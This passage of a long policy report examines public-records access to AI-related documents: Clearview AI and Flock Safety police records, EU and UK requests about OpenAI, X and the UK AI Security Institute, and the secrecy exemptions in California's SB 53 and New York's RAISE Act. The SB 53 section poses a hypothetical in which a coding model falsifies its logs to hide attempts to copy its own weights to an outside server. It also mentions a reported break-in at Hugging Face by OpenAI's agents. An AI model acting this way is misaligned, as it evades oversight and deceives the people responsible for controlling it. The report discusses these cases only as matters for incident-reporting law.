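Records from Massachusetts towns, posted by the ACLU of Massachusetts, document the same sales campaign as Atlanta's. A slide deck by Clearview AI (2021), filed under Wellesley, lists Clement's entire memo as "Attachment A". Police in Medway received an advertisement for a free trial, POLICE Magazine's *Solve crimes and save lives instantly with face search* (2019). Six days later, police in Tyngsborough received PoliceOne's *How To Solve Crimes Instantly with Face Search* (2019), which claimed more than 400 agencies as users.

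To keep this material private, Clearview would have had to persuade every department that held it. If each department decided independently and had a 3% chance of releasing such a file, 100 requests would produce at least one release about 95% of the time. Real departments are less independent, since a company can warn them all, and many held nothing. But police in Georgia and Massachusetts have different lawyers. Federal agencies can coordinate much more easily. When Protect Democracy wrote to four of them about the White House framework, one office refused on behalf of all four.

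Clearview would also have struggled to call its sales material secret, because it had sent the material to police all over the country. The heading on Clement's memo offered little protection either. As his client, Clearview could have kept his advice private, but a client who shares a lawyer's memo with potential customers usually gives up attorney-client privilege. Under Georgia law, a company that wants to protect trade secrets in a bid is also expected to attach a sworn statement identifying them.

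Local offices are not always more willing than federal ones to release records. In February 2020, the Legal Aid Society requested records about Clearview from the New York police. According to Hendrix and Carter (2021), the department's emails with the company became public only after a lawsuit over that request, more than a year after Atlanta's records made the company famous.

Sending more requests also does not help if no department keeps the record. Martinez said that training manuals on facial recognition were "almost nonexistent". In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sent requests to dozens of police agencies about Draft One, an AI product from the company Axon that writes police reports. EFF found that the product gave agencies no way to pick out the reports containing AI-written text. EFF did obtain emails, policies and software settings, which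 were enough to describe how the product worked but not to check its output in bulk.

### Bans, lawsuits and a larger contract

New Jersey barred its police from using Clearview in the same month as Hill's article. The Los Angeles police banned commercial facial recognition in November 2020 after BuzzFeed News asked about searches in the leaked data, so the Atlanta records had little direct influence on that ban.

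Lawsuits soon followed, and by August 2020 the plaintiffs included the ACLU and Vermont's attorney general, according to the law firm Covington (2020). Illinois residents brought class actions under a state law that requires companies to get people's consent before using their faceprints. These cases concerned the scraping that Clement had described in his memo. The records therefore helped expose the practice, though the plaintiffs still had to prove that it was illegal.

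The clearest restriction came from the ACLU's case, which Clearview settled by agreeing not to sell its database to private companies or individuals, as Hill explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Your Face Belongs to Us*. Regulators in Canada, Australia and several European countries found that the company had broken their laws. By September 2023 Clearview had stopped doing business in Europe but had not paid any of its fines. Congress passed no law on facial recognition, though Hill thought there had been real momentum for one until the pandemic.

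The settlement left Clearview free to sell to police, and the Atlanta police, whose records had exposed the company, later bought more from it. A requester in MuckRock's *ORA Request* (2025) cites an Atlanta purchase order from May 2024 for $97,081, about 16 times the price of the original deal. Clearview did start requiring a supervisor's approval for free trials after March 2020.

Others kept requesting records. In September 2023, for example, Beryl Lipton asked a California agency for its agreements with Clearview AI (*Clearview AI contracts and policies*).

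### Subpoenas to the people who asked

In August 2021, Clearview served subpoenas on Open the Government, Martinez and Lucy Parsons Labs, a police accountability group he had founded. According to Politico's *'Chilling': Facial recognition firm Clearview AI hits watchdog groups with subpoenas* (2021), Clearview demanded their correspondence with journalists and what they had learned about the company through records requests. Biometric Update reported that the demands covered material gathered over four years.

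None of the three was a party to the lawsuits against Clearview. In a reverse suit, a company sues the agency that holds the records, but these subpoenas went to the people who had requested them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Clearview's lawyer said the company needed the material for its defense in the combined privacy cases. Parties to a lawsuit routinely subpoena outsiders, but these cases were about whether Clearview could collect people's facial data without consent, and it is hard to see what a requester's emails to a reporter would add to that question. As for the released records, Techdirt's *Clearview Tosses Subpoena To Non-Party Transparency Advocates* (2021) pointed out that Clearview could find the requests on MuckRock.

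Politico published its report on September 24. Within days Clearview withdrew the subpoenas, and its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, cited "my strong view of freedom of the press", according to FedScoop's *Facial recognition contractor Clearview AI withdraws subpoenas served on nonprofit*. No judge ruled on the subpoenas, so the episode set no precedent to protect later requesters. A small group that receives such a subpoena may have to pay a lawyer even if it would win in court. Posting released records online gives a company less reason to demand them, but it doesn't protect private messages with reporters.

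### Flock Safety's scripts in 2026

Local records requests have since shown how another AI company, Flock Safety, deals with police. Flock sells AI cameras that read license plates and record when and where each car passed. WVXU's *How Flock Safety broke into Northern Kentucky* (2026) draws on emails between the company and five police departments. Flock brought officers free food and offered free trials, then used discounts to press for contracts. It priced its entry-level systems low enough for departments to sign up without asking elected officials.

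On May 11, 2026, a police captain in Newport, Kentucky, urged city commissioners to buy Flock's cameras. He followed an outline that Flock had given him, and the company later sent more talking points in "board-friendly" language. The captain told WVXU that this helped him give accurate answers.

Records from other states suggest that this was company practice, not one salesperson's habit. A resident asked the police chief at the College of William & Mary in Virginia how Flock's data was shared, and the chief passed the question on to Flock. A Flock vice president replied with scripted questions and answers that did not directly address it, and told the chief to forward the email "as-is", according to Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism at WHRO's *Inside Virginia’s city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock protests* (2026). Connecticut Public's *Emails show Flock stayed close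 to CT police as camera backlash grew* (2026) found talking points and offers of pizza in emails from three more departments.

Suppliers normally stay in touch with their customers, and Flock knows its own product best. Ken Barone, a policy researcher at the University of Connecticut, doubted that a few pizzas would change a purchasing decision. The scripts are more troubling, because commissioners and residents could easily mistake a company's sales points for the police department's own assessment.

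By early October all five Kentucky departments had ended or paused their dealings with Flock. WVXU published the emails on October 15, so its report cannot have caused those decisions. Residents had been objecting since May.

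## Requests in the European Union and the United Kingdom

AI developers send suggestions to officials who are writing the rules for their products. In 2023, TIME magazine used the European Union's access law to get one of these documents, a paper by OpenAI on the EU's AI Act. The UK has a separate law, under which a regulator can order a government department to release records.

### How a request to the EU works

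Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents that the EU's institutions hold, including those they receive from companies. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2001/1049* explains that EU citizens, residents and businesses have the right to request these documents. The institutions may also accept requests from other people, and no requester has to give a reason.

The institution has 15 working days from registering a request to answer it, and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the requester can file a confirmatory application, which asks the same institution to reconsider within the same time limits. After a second refusal, the requester can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates for free but can only recommend a release. The requester can instead sue in the EU's General Court, which requires a lawyer. If the court annuls the refusal, the institution makes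 a new decision. The requester has about two months to sue, and a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend that deadline.

Article 4 of the regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 4 Exceptions* (2001), lists the grounds for refusal. An institution must refuse if disclosure would harm interests such as public security, international relations or personal privacy. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. A similar exception covers documents about decisions the institution has not yet made, but only if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The EU's Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly for documents about proposed laws. In *Access Info Europe* (2013), it ruled against the Council, which represents national governments, for withholding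 the names of countries that had proposed amendments to a draft law.

### OpenAI's paper on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. By 2022 lawmakers were considering whether those rules should also cover general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents that TIME requested from the European Commission. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the proposed AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, even though customers could use it in high-risk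 ways, and described its safety measures at length.

Perrigo compared these requests with a text that the European Parliament had approved on June 14, 2023. That text was only Parliament's negotiating position, so the law adopted in 2024 is a better measure of what OpenAI got:

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | High-risk status depends mainly on intended use. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. |
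| Drop a clause making systems high-risk if people could mistake their output for authentic human work | The clause is absent. Providers must mark AI-generated content. |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can escape the high-risk rules, unless they profile people. |
| Allow quick safety updates without a lengthy new assessment | Substantial changes to a high-risk system still require a new assessment, but changes planned in advance may not. |

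OpenAI got most of what it wanted on the high-risk rules. The documents are evidence that it tried to influence the law, but they do not prove that its efforts changed the outcome. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, and lawmakers might have reached the same result on their own, because a model with thousands of uses fits poorly into a list of risky uses. OpenAI said it had commented at policymakers' request. None of the documents Perrigo describes shows an official adopting OpenAI's wording or citing its paper as the reason for an amendment.

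Whether OpenAI weakened the law also depends on which earlier text the final Act is compared with. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The final Act has such rules, and it also requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce those risks and ensure cybersecurity (EPRS, 2025). OpenAI therefore has more duties than it would have had under the 2021 proposal, but fewer than under the amendments it opposed.

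Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that one exemption added after the paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". His comment is good evidence that the exemption matched OpenAI's request. To show that the paper led to the exemption, a requester would need officials' notes on the paper, dated drafts of the amendments and any messages forwarding OpenAI's proposals. The Council also received the paper, so it may hold some of these records.

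TIME published the paper in June 2023. Negotiators did not agree on a text until December 9, according to European Sources Online, so critics could still use the paper to argue about the law.

The European Commission does not always release records of its dealings with companies that want to shape a law. It refused to give a journalist wider access to four documents about meetings with Thorn, an organization that sells tools for detecting child sexual abuse material. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request* reports that the Commission maintained its refusal after the European Ombudsman recommended wider access.

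### Records on the AI Act and its code of practice

Other requests about the Act took longer. In April 2023 a nongovernmental organization asked the Commission's trade department for all its correspondence on the proposal, but had received no reply by June. The Commission eventually identified 14 documents, withheld two and redacted two others, saying that disclosure could harm international relations. According to the European Ombudsman (2024), the dispute ended in November 2024. By then the Act was already law, and the Commission had agreed to wider access because time had passed.

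A later request concerned the code of practice, a voluntary guide that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies, researchers and campaigners commented on each version. On December 5, 2025, the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked who had taken part and what they had submitted about systemic risks. He also asked what two consultancies, Intellera and Wavestone, had done for the Commission. Campaign groups had previously accused the consultancies that supported the drafting of having conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

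The correspondence is on AsktheEU, a website for requests to EU institutions. The Commission extended its deadline from January 8 to January 29, 2026, then missed it. On February 10 it asked Carvalho to explain his purpose and narrow the request to 15 documents. In his reply, he objected that no EU legislation or case law sets such a limit. Using the Commission's list, he counted about 1,000 feedback forms on the drafts and 427 submissions to an earlier consultation.

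Carvalho offered to take only the feedback on safety and security. The Commission later sent three messages with 17 attachments, some of which may be cover letters. Even if all 17 were records, they would be a tiny part of what the Commission held. The Commission has to check every submission for personal data and business secrets, so some limit is reasonable, but a limit of 15 documents would not let a researcher compare what AI companies and their critics asked for. Carvalho could have stayed within the limit by first asking for the submissions of a few named developers.

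### The Commission's refusal to release X's risk report

A case about X, the social media platform that later merged with xAI, is the best guide to how the Commission treats a company's own safety documents. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess each year how their services might spread illegal content, harm minors or violate fundamental rights. The Commission received X's first report on September 14, 2023. Two weeks later Alexander Fanta, a journalist at Follow the Money, asked for it in a request titled *X's DSA risk assessment*.

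The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X, and in June 2024 it refused again, citing the investigation as well. It relied on a general presumption, which lets an institution withhold a whole category of documents without examining each one. EU courts allow this for some kinds of file.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) rejected that approach. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, reasoned that X could not expect the whole report to stay secret when the law required it to publish a version. X had by then published a redacted version. In November 2025 she recommended that the Commission examine the full report, including the redacted passages, and release as much as possible.

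The Commission declined, arguing that if X did not answer a consultation, officials would have to judge what was commercially sensitive. Anjinho replied that by this reasoning no institution could release a document written by a company. The Commission also called the interest in checking X's compliance private, which was its weakest argument because the report concerned risks to millions of users.

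Anjinho closed the case on May 7, 2026, with a finding of maladministration, more than 31 months after the request. Fanta still did not get the redacted passages, and the deadline for suing over the 2024 refusal had long passed.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the confidentiality of what they learn. The protected interests include trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general start date, but Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025. The same rule covers documents that developers of general-purpose models must supply.

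Regulation 1049/2001 still applies to these documents despite Article 78. Under Recital 167, officials must respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and the access regulation is Union law. The Commission must therefore still process a request, and Article 78 does not make everything a developer writes confidential.

In practice, the article will probably help the Commission refuse requests. In the X case, the Commission relied on similar secrecy rules to argue that risk reports belonged to a protected file. Anjinho's best answer was that platforms must publish those reports. The AI Act does not generally require developers to publish their safety reports, so a requester would have a weaker reply. A 2020 Court of Justice ruling is more helpful to requesters. The court let the EU's medicines agency release a drug company's clinical study report because the company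 had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. A requester could ask the Commission to demand the same precision from an AI developer.

The Commission may sometimes have nothing to release. Developers that sign the code keep technical documentation on their models and give it to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises them, on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The office should receive more after it gains enforcement powers in August 2026. A spokesperson said the Commission would then ensure access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But if the Commission obtains a document while investigating a developer, it can also cite the exception for investigations.

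### How a request works in Britain

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone, anywhere, ask a public body for information. The body must answer promptly and within 20 working days, though it may take longer to weigh the public interest. A central government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer.

A requester who gets a refusal normally asks the department for an internal review, then complains to the Information Commissioner for free. The Commissioner issues a binding decision notice. Either side can appeal to a tribunal, where the requester pays no fee and does not need a lawyer.

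Most of the relevant exemptions are subject to a public interest test. The department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The test applies to section 24 (national security), section 35 (the making of government policy), section 36 (the effective conduct of public affairs) and section 43 (trade secrets and commercial interests). It does not apply to section 23, which covers information from or about the intelligence agencies.

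Section 41 covers information that someone outside the government supplied in confidence. The department must show that disclosure would be a breach of confidence for which it could be sued. The section has no separate public interest test, but a public interest defense can defeat such a claim. Unlike the separate test, this defense starts from a presumption in favor of secrecy.

### Requests about OpenAI and the AI Security Institute

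The UK government publishes some kinds of agreements with AI companies that the US government does not. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* covers infrastructure, public services and the exchange of technical information about models' capabilities and security risks. But the memorandum is broader and vaguer than a testing agreement, so it does not reveal the terms on which UK AISI tests OpenAI's models.

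Valliance, an AI consultancy, asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) what the UK's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI had achieved. It also asked which problems the government had prioritized and how many projects had moved beyond experiments, according to *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026). Seven months after the memorandum was announced, the department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum", according to *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (UKTN, 2026).

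The department gave this useful answer without releasing any document that OpenAI might call confidential. The answer covers only one department's trials under one agreement, not other departments' use of ChatGPT or UK AISI's safety tests. Valliance sells help with adopting AI, so it had a commercial reason to publicize slow progress. No internal review or decision notice is publicly known.

No request for UK AISI's test results is publicly known either. The closest was about how the institute chose guests for a conference it was planning in San Francisco and what public money it would spend. DSIT's *Response* (2024) disclosed part of the information after seven days. Requests about the institute may now need to go to the Cabinet Office, since the AI Security Institute describes itself as part of that department.

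A request for one of the AI Security Institute's test reports would face several exemptions. Section 24 could cover working attack methods, and section 23 could cover anything from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Section 41 would protect what a developer supplied in confidence but, like Exemption 4 in the US, probably not results the institute's own staff produced. The institute could also cite plans to publish the research. It has already published some of it in summary form. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes a report on two years of testing. A report on trends is less useful to someone studying one company, so a request for the date, method and main scores of a test on one released model would be worth trying.

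### What the Commissioner has decided

The best-documented British dispute over a department's contacts with a large AI company concerns Amazon. Someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for information on ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment by its cloud business. The department released some of the information, withheld the rest under sections 36, 40 (personal data) and 43, and upheld that decision at internal review. The requester did not contest the withholding of personal data. In December 2025 the Information Commissioner accepted the department's use of sections 36 and 43 (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025).

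Departments have also successfully relied on the exemption for policy-making. In March 2026 the Commissioner let the health department withhold information about Palantir's contract to run a data platform for the National Health Service (ICO's *Department of Health & Social Care (DHSC)* (2026)). This result is surprising because the contract was signed in 2023, unless the information concerned a later decision, such as whether to extend it.

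The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) is closer to AI safety testing. The requester wanted the evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications. In June the Commissioner let the Home Office withhold it under sections 35 and 41. This is a bad sign for anyone seeking government evaluations of AI, but a requester can ask again once the policy is settled, because section 35 then no longer protects statistics that informed the decision.

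A complaint can lead a department to release records even when the Commissioner rules in its favour. DSIT had cited national security in refusing two parts of a request about the 2024 general election. During the Commissioner's investigation, it supplied one part in full and released a redacted version of a report it had withheld. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) then upheld the redactions.

Requesters can appeal the Commissioner's decisions to the tribunal. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a tax specialist, asked the tax authority, HMRC, whether its staff used large language models to check claims for research tax relief. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. After Elsbury complained to the Commissioner, HMRC decided instead that it should neither confirm nor deny holding any (SCL, *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative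 AI tools*, 2025). The Commissioner accepted this change, but the tribunal overruled them both and ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information.

### Comparison with the United States

EU and UK law both allow requesters to argue that the public needs to read a company's safety report, whereas Exemption 4 of the US FOIA does not. The two laws place the burden differently. An EU requester has to identify a public interest strong enough to override the company's interest. Wyatt's *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* examines how the Court of Justice has interpreted that test, and its title suggests that the override is weak.

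The British test is better for requesters because the department must release the information if the public interests for and against disclosure are evenly balanced. In 2006 a tribunal applied the test and ordered Derry City Council to disclose the terms it had agreed with the airline Ryanair for using the city's airport, despite the claim of commercial secrecy. The tribunal also held that a negotiated contract was not information the council had "obtained" from Ryanair, so section 41 did not apply. A requester could make both arguments about UK AISI's agreements with AI developers.

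Britain's system is also the only one of the three in which a requester can get a binding decision without going to a court or tribunal. In the US, the Office of Government Information Services can only mediate, and the EU's Ombudsman can only make recommendations. However, a British department can appeal the decision, and ministers can in rare cases veto an order to disclose.

An American whose FOIA request fails could file a request in Britain, because UK AISI and CAISI have tested some models together and UK AISI should hold its own records of that work. The British government could claim an exemption for information the US supplied in confidence, on the grounds that releasing it would damage relations between the two countries. That exemption is subject to the public interest test, and it would be much harder to apply to results that British staff produced themselves.

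## State laws that collect AI safety reports and exempt them from disclosure

Federal agencies learn about frontier models mostly from what developers volunteer. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report on safety, so state offices should receive incident reports and risk assessments that companies would rarely share voluntarily. The same laws exempt those records from freedom of information requests.

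### What California companies publish and what they report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It covers frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Several duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these documents:

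| Document | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model, in which a large developer also summarizes its risk assessments and their results | By the model's release | The public |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
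| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Summary of a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, as well as deaths or injuries resulting from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic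 risk.

SB 53 makes the incident reports and internal-use summaries "exempt from the California Public Records Act". The Office of Emergency Services can withhold even the harmless parts, because it does not have to show that releasing a particular passage would cause harm. This is stricter than Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission must still process a request. The exemption also covers whistleblowers' reports and appears to cover incident reports from members of the public. The FTC released complaints about ChatGPT with consumers' names removed, but California could withhold a similar complaint if someone submitted it as a critical safety incident.

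Starting January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not require the office to publish this report, but does not exempt it from disclosure either, so anyone should be able to request it. The report may contain very little, because so few companies train models this large that even the type of incident could identify one. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and the report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries.

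### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses most of the same definitions and publication duties. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred.

The amended text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law. It also includes an exemption for the internal-use summaries, but that exemption cites section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* also cites section 1421. The mistake may come from California's law, which puts the duty to file summaries in its section on transparency.

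A requester could argue that the summaries are therefore open to requests. The argument is worth making but would probably fail. The act separately exempts any report that the office passes to another government body, so a literal reading would exempt that copy but not the original held by the office. Even if a judge accepted that reading, the office could still withhold trade secrets under the Freedom of Information Law's own exemption.

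Other New York records look easier to get. Large developers must file statements that name their owners, including anyone with at least 5% of a privately held company, and the RAISE Act does not exempt these statements from disclosure. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. It can also consider regulations that require more information to be published, including about past incidents, so New York might be able to disclose more than California without passing a new law. The office's first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2028.

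### Legal status and federal attempts to override the laws

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither measure is a statute.

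The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, threatens these laws more directly. As introduced on July 23, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reports that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law among those the bill would displace. On November 19 one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws survive, but the full text of that version was not yet public at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The incoming Democratic majorities in Congress probably improve the state laws' chances of surviving.

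If Congress moved incident reporting to a federal agency, FOIA would apply to the reports. The bill calls its reporting channel confidential, but unless Congress also cited Exemption 3 in the bill, the agency would have to rely mainly on Exemption 4 to withhold the reports.

Federal rules could also reduce the information California receives, even if SB 53 remains in force. The state may let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting standard, and SB 53, unlike New York's law, does not require them to send the state a copy of what they report. Incidents reported only to the federal government could then be missing from California's yearly report.

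### One incident under California's rules

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use to write code has been falsifying its activity logs. The false entries hid repeated attempts to copy the model's weights to an outside server. Nobody was hurt, and the company has not released the model.

The company must first decide whether the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it concludes that the episode does not, it has no duty to file an incident report. If it concludes that the episode does, the rules work as follows:

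| Date | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Engineers discover the false logs | The company |
| By March 16 | The company files a short description, the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
| Any time afterward | The office may forward the report | The Governor, the Legislature, state agencies or the federal government |
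| Next quarterly filing | The company summarizes any new assessment of risk from internal use | Staff at the office who need to know |
| Release of the model, if it happens | The company publishes a transparency report | The public |
| About January 1, 2028 | The office includes the incident in its yearly totals | The Governor and the Legislature, then anyone who requests the report |

The transparency report would have to summarize the company's risk assessments, but SB 53 does not expressly require it to mention the incident. The company might be able to say nothing about the logs, but it could not safely write that its monitoring had always worked, because it must not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

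A journalist who asked for the incident report would be refused. A request for records that the exemption does not mention, such as the office's instructions for reviewing reports, its staffing and a count of the reports it has received, would have a better chance. The office could still invoke a general exemption in the Public Records Act, which applies when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure, but it would have trouble justifying that for a total count or a blank form.

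If the office had forwarded the report to a federal agency, the journalist could also file a FOIA request. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies, and a state law does not count as a statute under Exemption 3. The agency would probably cite Exemption 4, or Exemption 7 if it was investigating.

An employee could tell the journalist directly, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not the press. A lawsuit would put the most on the public record, but only the Attorney General can sue over a company's failure to comply with the reporting rules, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Attorney General would have little reason to sue a company that reported on time and followed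 its own framework.

It is unclear whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met SB 53's reporting threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the threshold covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and that advocates want to lower it to cover such hacks. That description omits deception by a model, which the law also covers and which might have applied. The exemption prevents a requester from settling the question by obtaining OpenAI's report, if it filed one.

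The public learned about the break-in in other ways, including OpenAI's own account. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

### Arguments for and against the exemption

The best argument for secrecy is that the state depends on companies to recognize and describe their own incidents. The definition of an incident leaves room for judgment, as the case of the falsified logs shows. A company that expects its report to appear in the news has a reason to decide that an incident doesn't qualify, or to have lawyers reduce the description to a few safe sentences. The officials who might have to respond would then know less.

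Disclosing these reports could also create security risks. A useful report on stolen weights would explain how the thief got in, and a report on a deceptive model would explain which monitoring failed. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access, and when it passed SB 53, it found that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

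Companies also have trade secrets to protect, particularly in the internal-use summaries, which could reveal what an unreleased model can do. But the Legislature did not mention trade secrets in its finding, and California law already protected them, as Waymo's case shows.

The finding supports a narrower rule than the one the Legislature adopted. The office could redact any dangerous details from a report and release the rest. The date of an incident, the company's name and whether the model was being used internally would seldom help an attacker once the company had fixed the problem. The exemption has no end date, so it covers a ten-year-old report on a retired model as fully as one on an ongoing incident.

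The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is also weaker when reporting is compulsory, as it is for car crashes. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But a company can much more easily claim that a model's deception doesn't count as an incident than that a crash doesn't, so disclosure would likely reduce candor somewhat.

The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot check what the state does with the reports. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review them but does not require it to investigate, reply to the company or warn anyone. If the office received an alarming report and took no action, a requester could not obtain the report to show this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies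 verify their claims, but under the exemption the public has to trust those government bodies too.

The Legislature and the Governor can provide some oversight, but the office decides whether to forward individual reports to them. Independent auditors might help too. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators dropped that requirement. The auditors' summaries would also have been exempt from records requests. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors, and in November a panel he had appointed recommended making independent testing mandatory.

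The same panel recommended broadening incident reporting and cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If legislators adopt those changes and keep the exemption, California will hold many more reports that the public can't request.

California could compromise by publishing the reports anonymously. Wei and Heim, who study how to design AI incident reporting, treat the anonymity of reporters as a separate choice from who receives the reports. NASA's reporting system for aviation safety removes identifying details and publishes individual accounts from pilots and others. Because there are so few frontier developers, removing a name might not hide the company, so California would probably also need to delay publication, for example until a year after the developer had fixed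 the problem.

### Whether compulsory publication makes up for the loss

The documents that companies must publish are in some ways better than what a records request produces. Anyone can read them without waiting for an agency to search its files or a company to object, and outsiders can check whether companies keep the promises in them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The group needed no confidential records to make this accusation, because the missing assessments were supposed to be public.

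The framework a company publishes under SB 53 describes what it plans to do, and its transparency report summarizes tests the company chose and interpreted. Neither has to describe what went wrong afterward. The company can also redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must explain the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted versions for five years, but SB 53 doesn't give readers the right that FOIA requesters have to ask a judge to review redactions.

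The largest gap concerns models that a company uses internally. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when the company makes a model available to others, so a developer can use a powerful model for months without publishing a report. During that time, the state may receive summaries of the risks, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

Compulsory publication may also be easier to challenge in court than confidential reporting to the state, which would raise fewer free speech and trade secret objections. xAI is challenging a different California law on both grounds. That law requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The case has reached a federal appeals court, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit*. A ruling for xAI could encourage a similar challenge to SB 53's publication rules.

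Published documents make up for much of the access lost to these exemptions when someone wants to know what a developer has promised and how it assessed a released model, but they help little with questions about a particular incident or how the state responded. A short public notice for each incident, with the company's name, the type of incident and whether the state had finished its review, would fill much of that gap without releasing the full report.

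## Delays, backlogs and appeals

Even when no exemption applies, a requester has to wait for an agency to find, review and release the records. Federal agencies routinely miss the limit of 20 working days, and the wait has grown as requests have increased and staff have left.

### Government-wide figures for 2025

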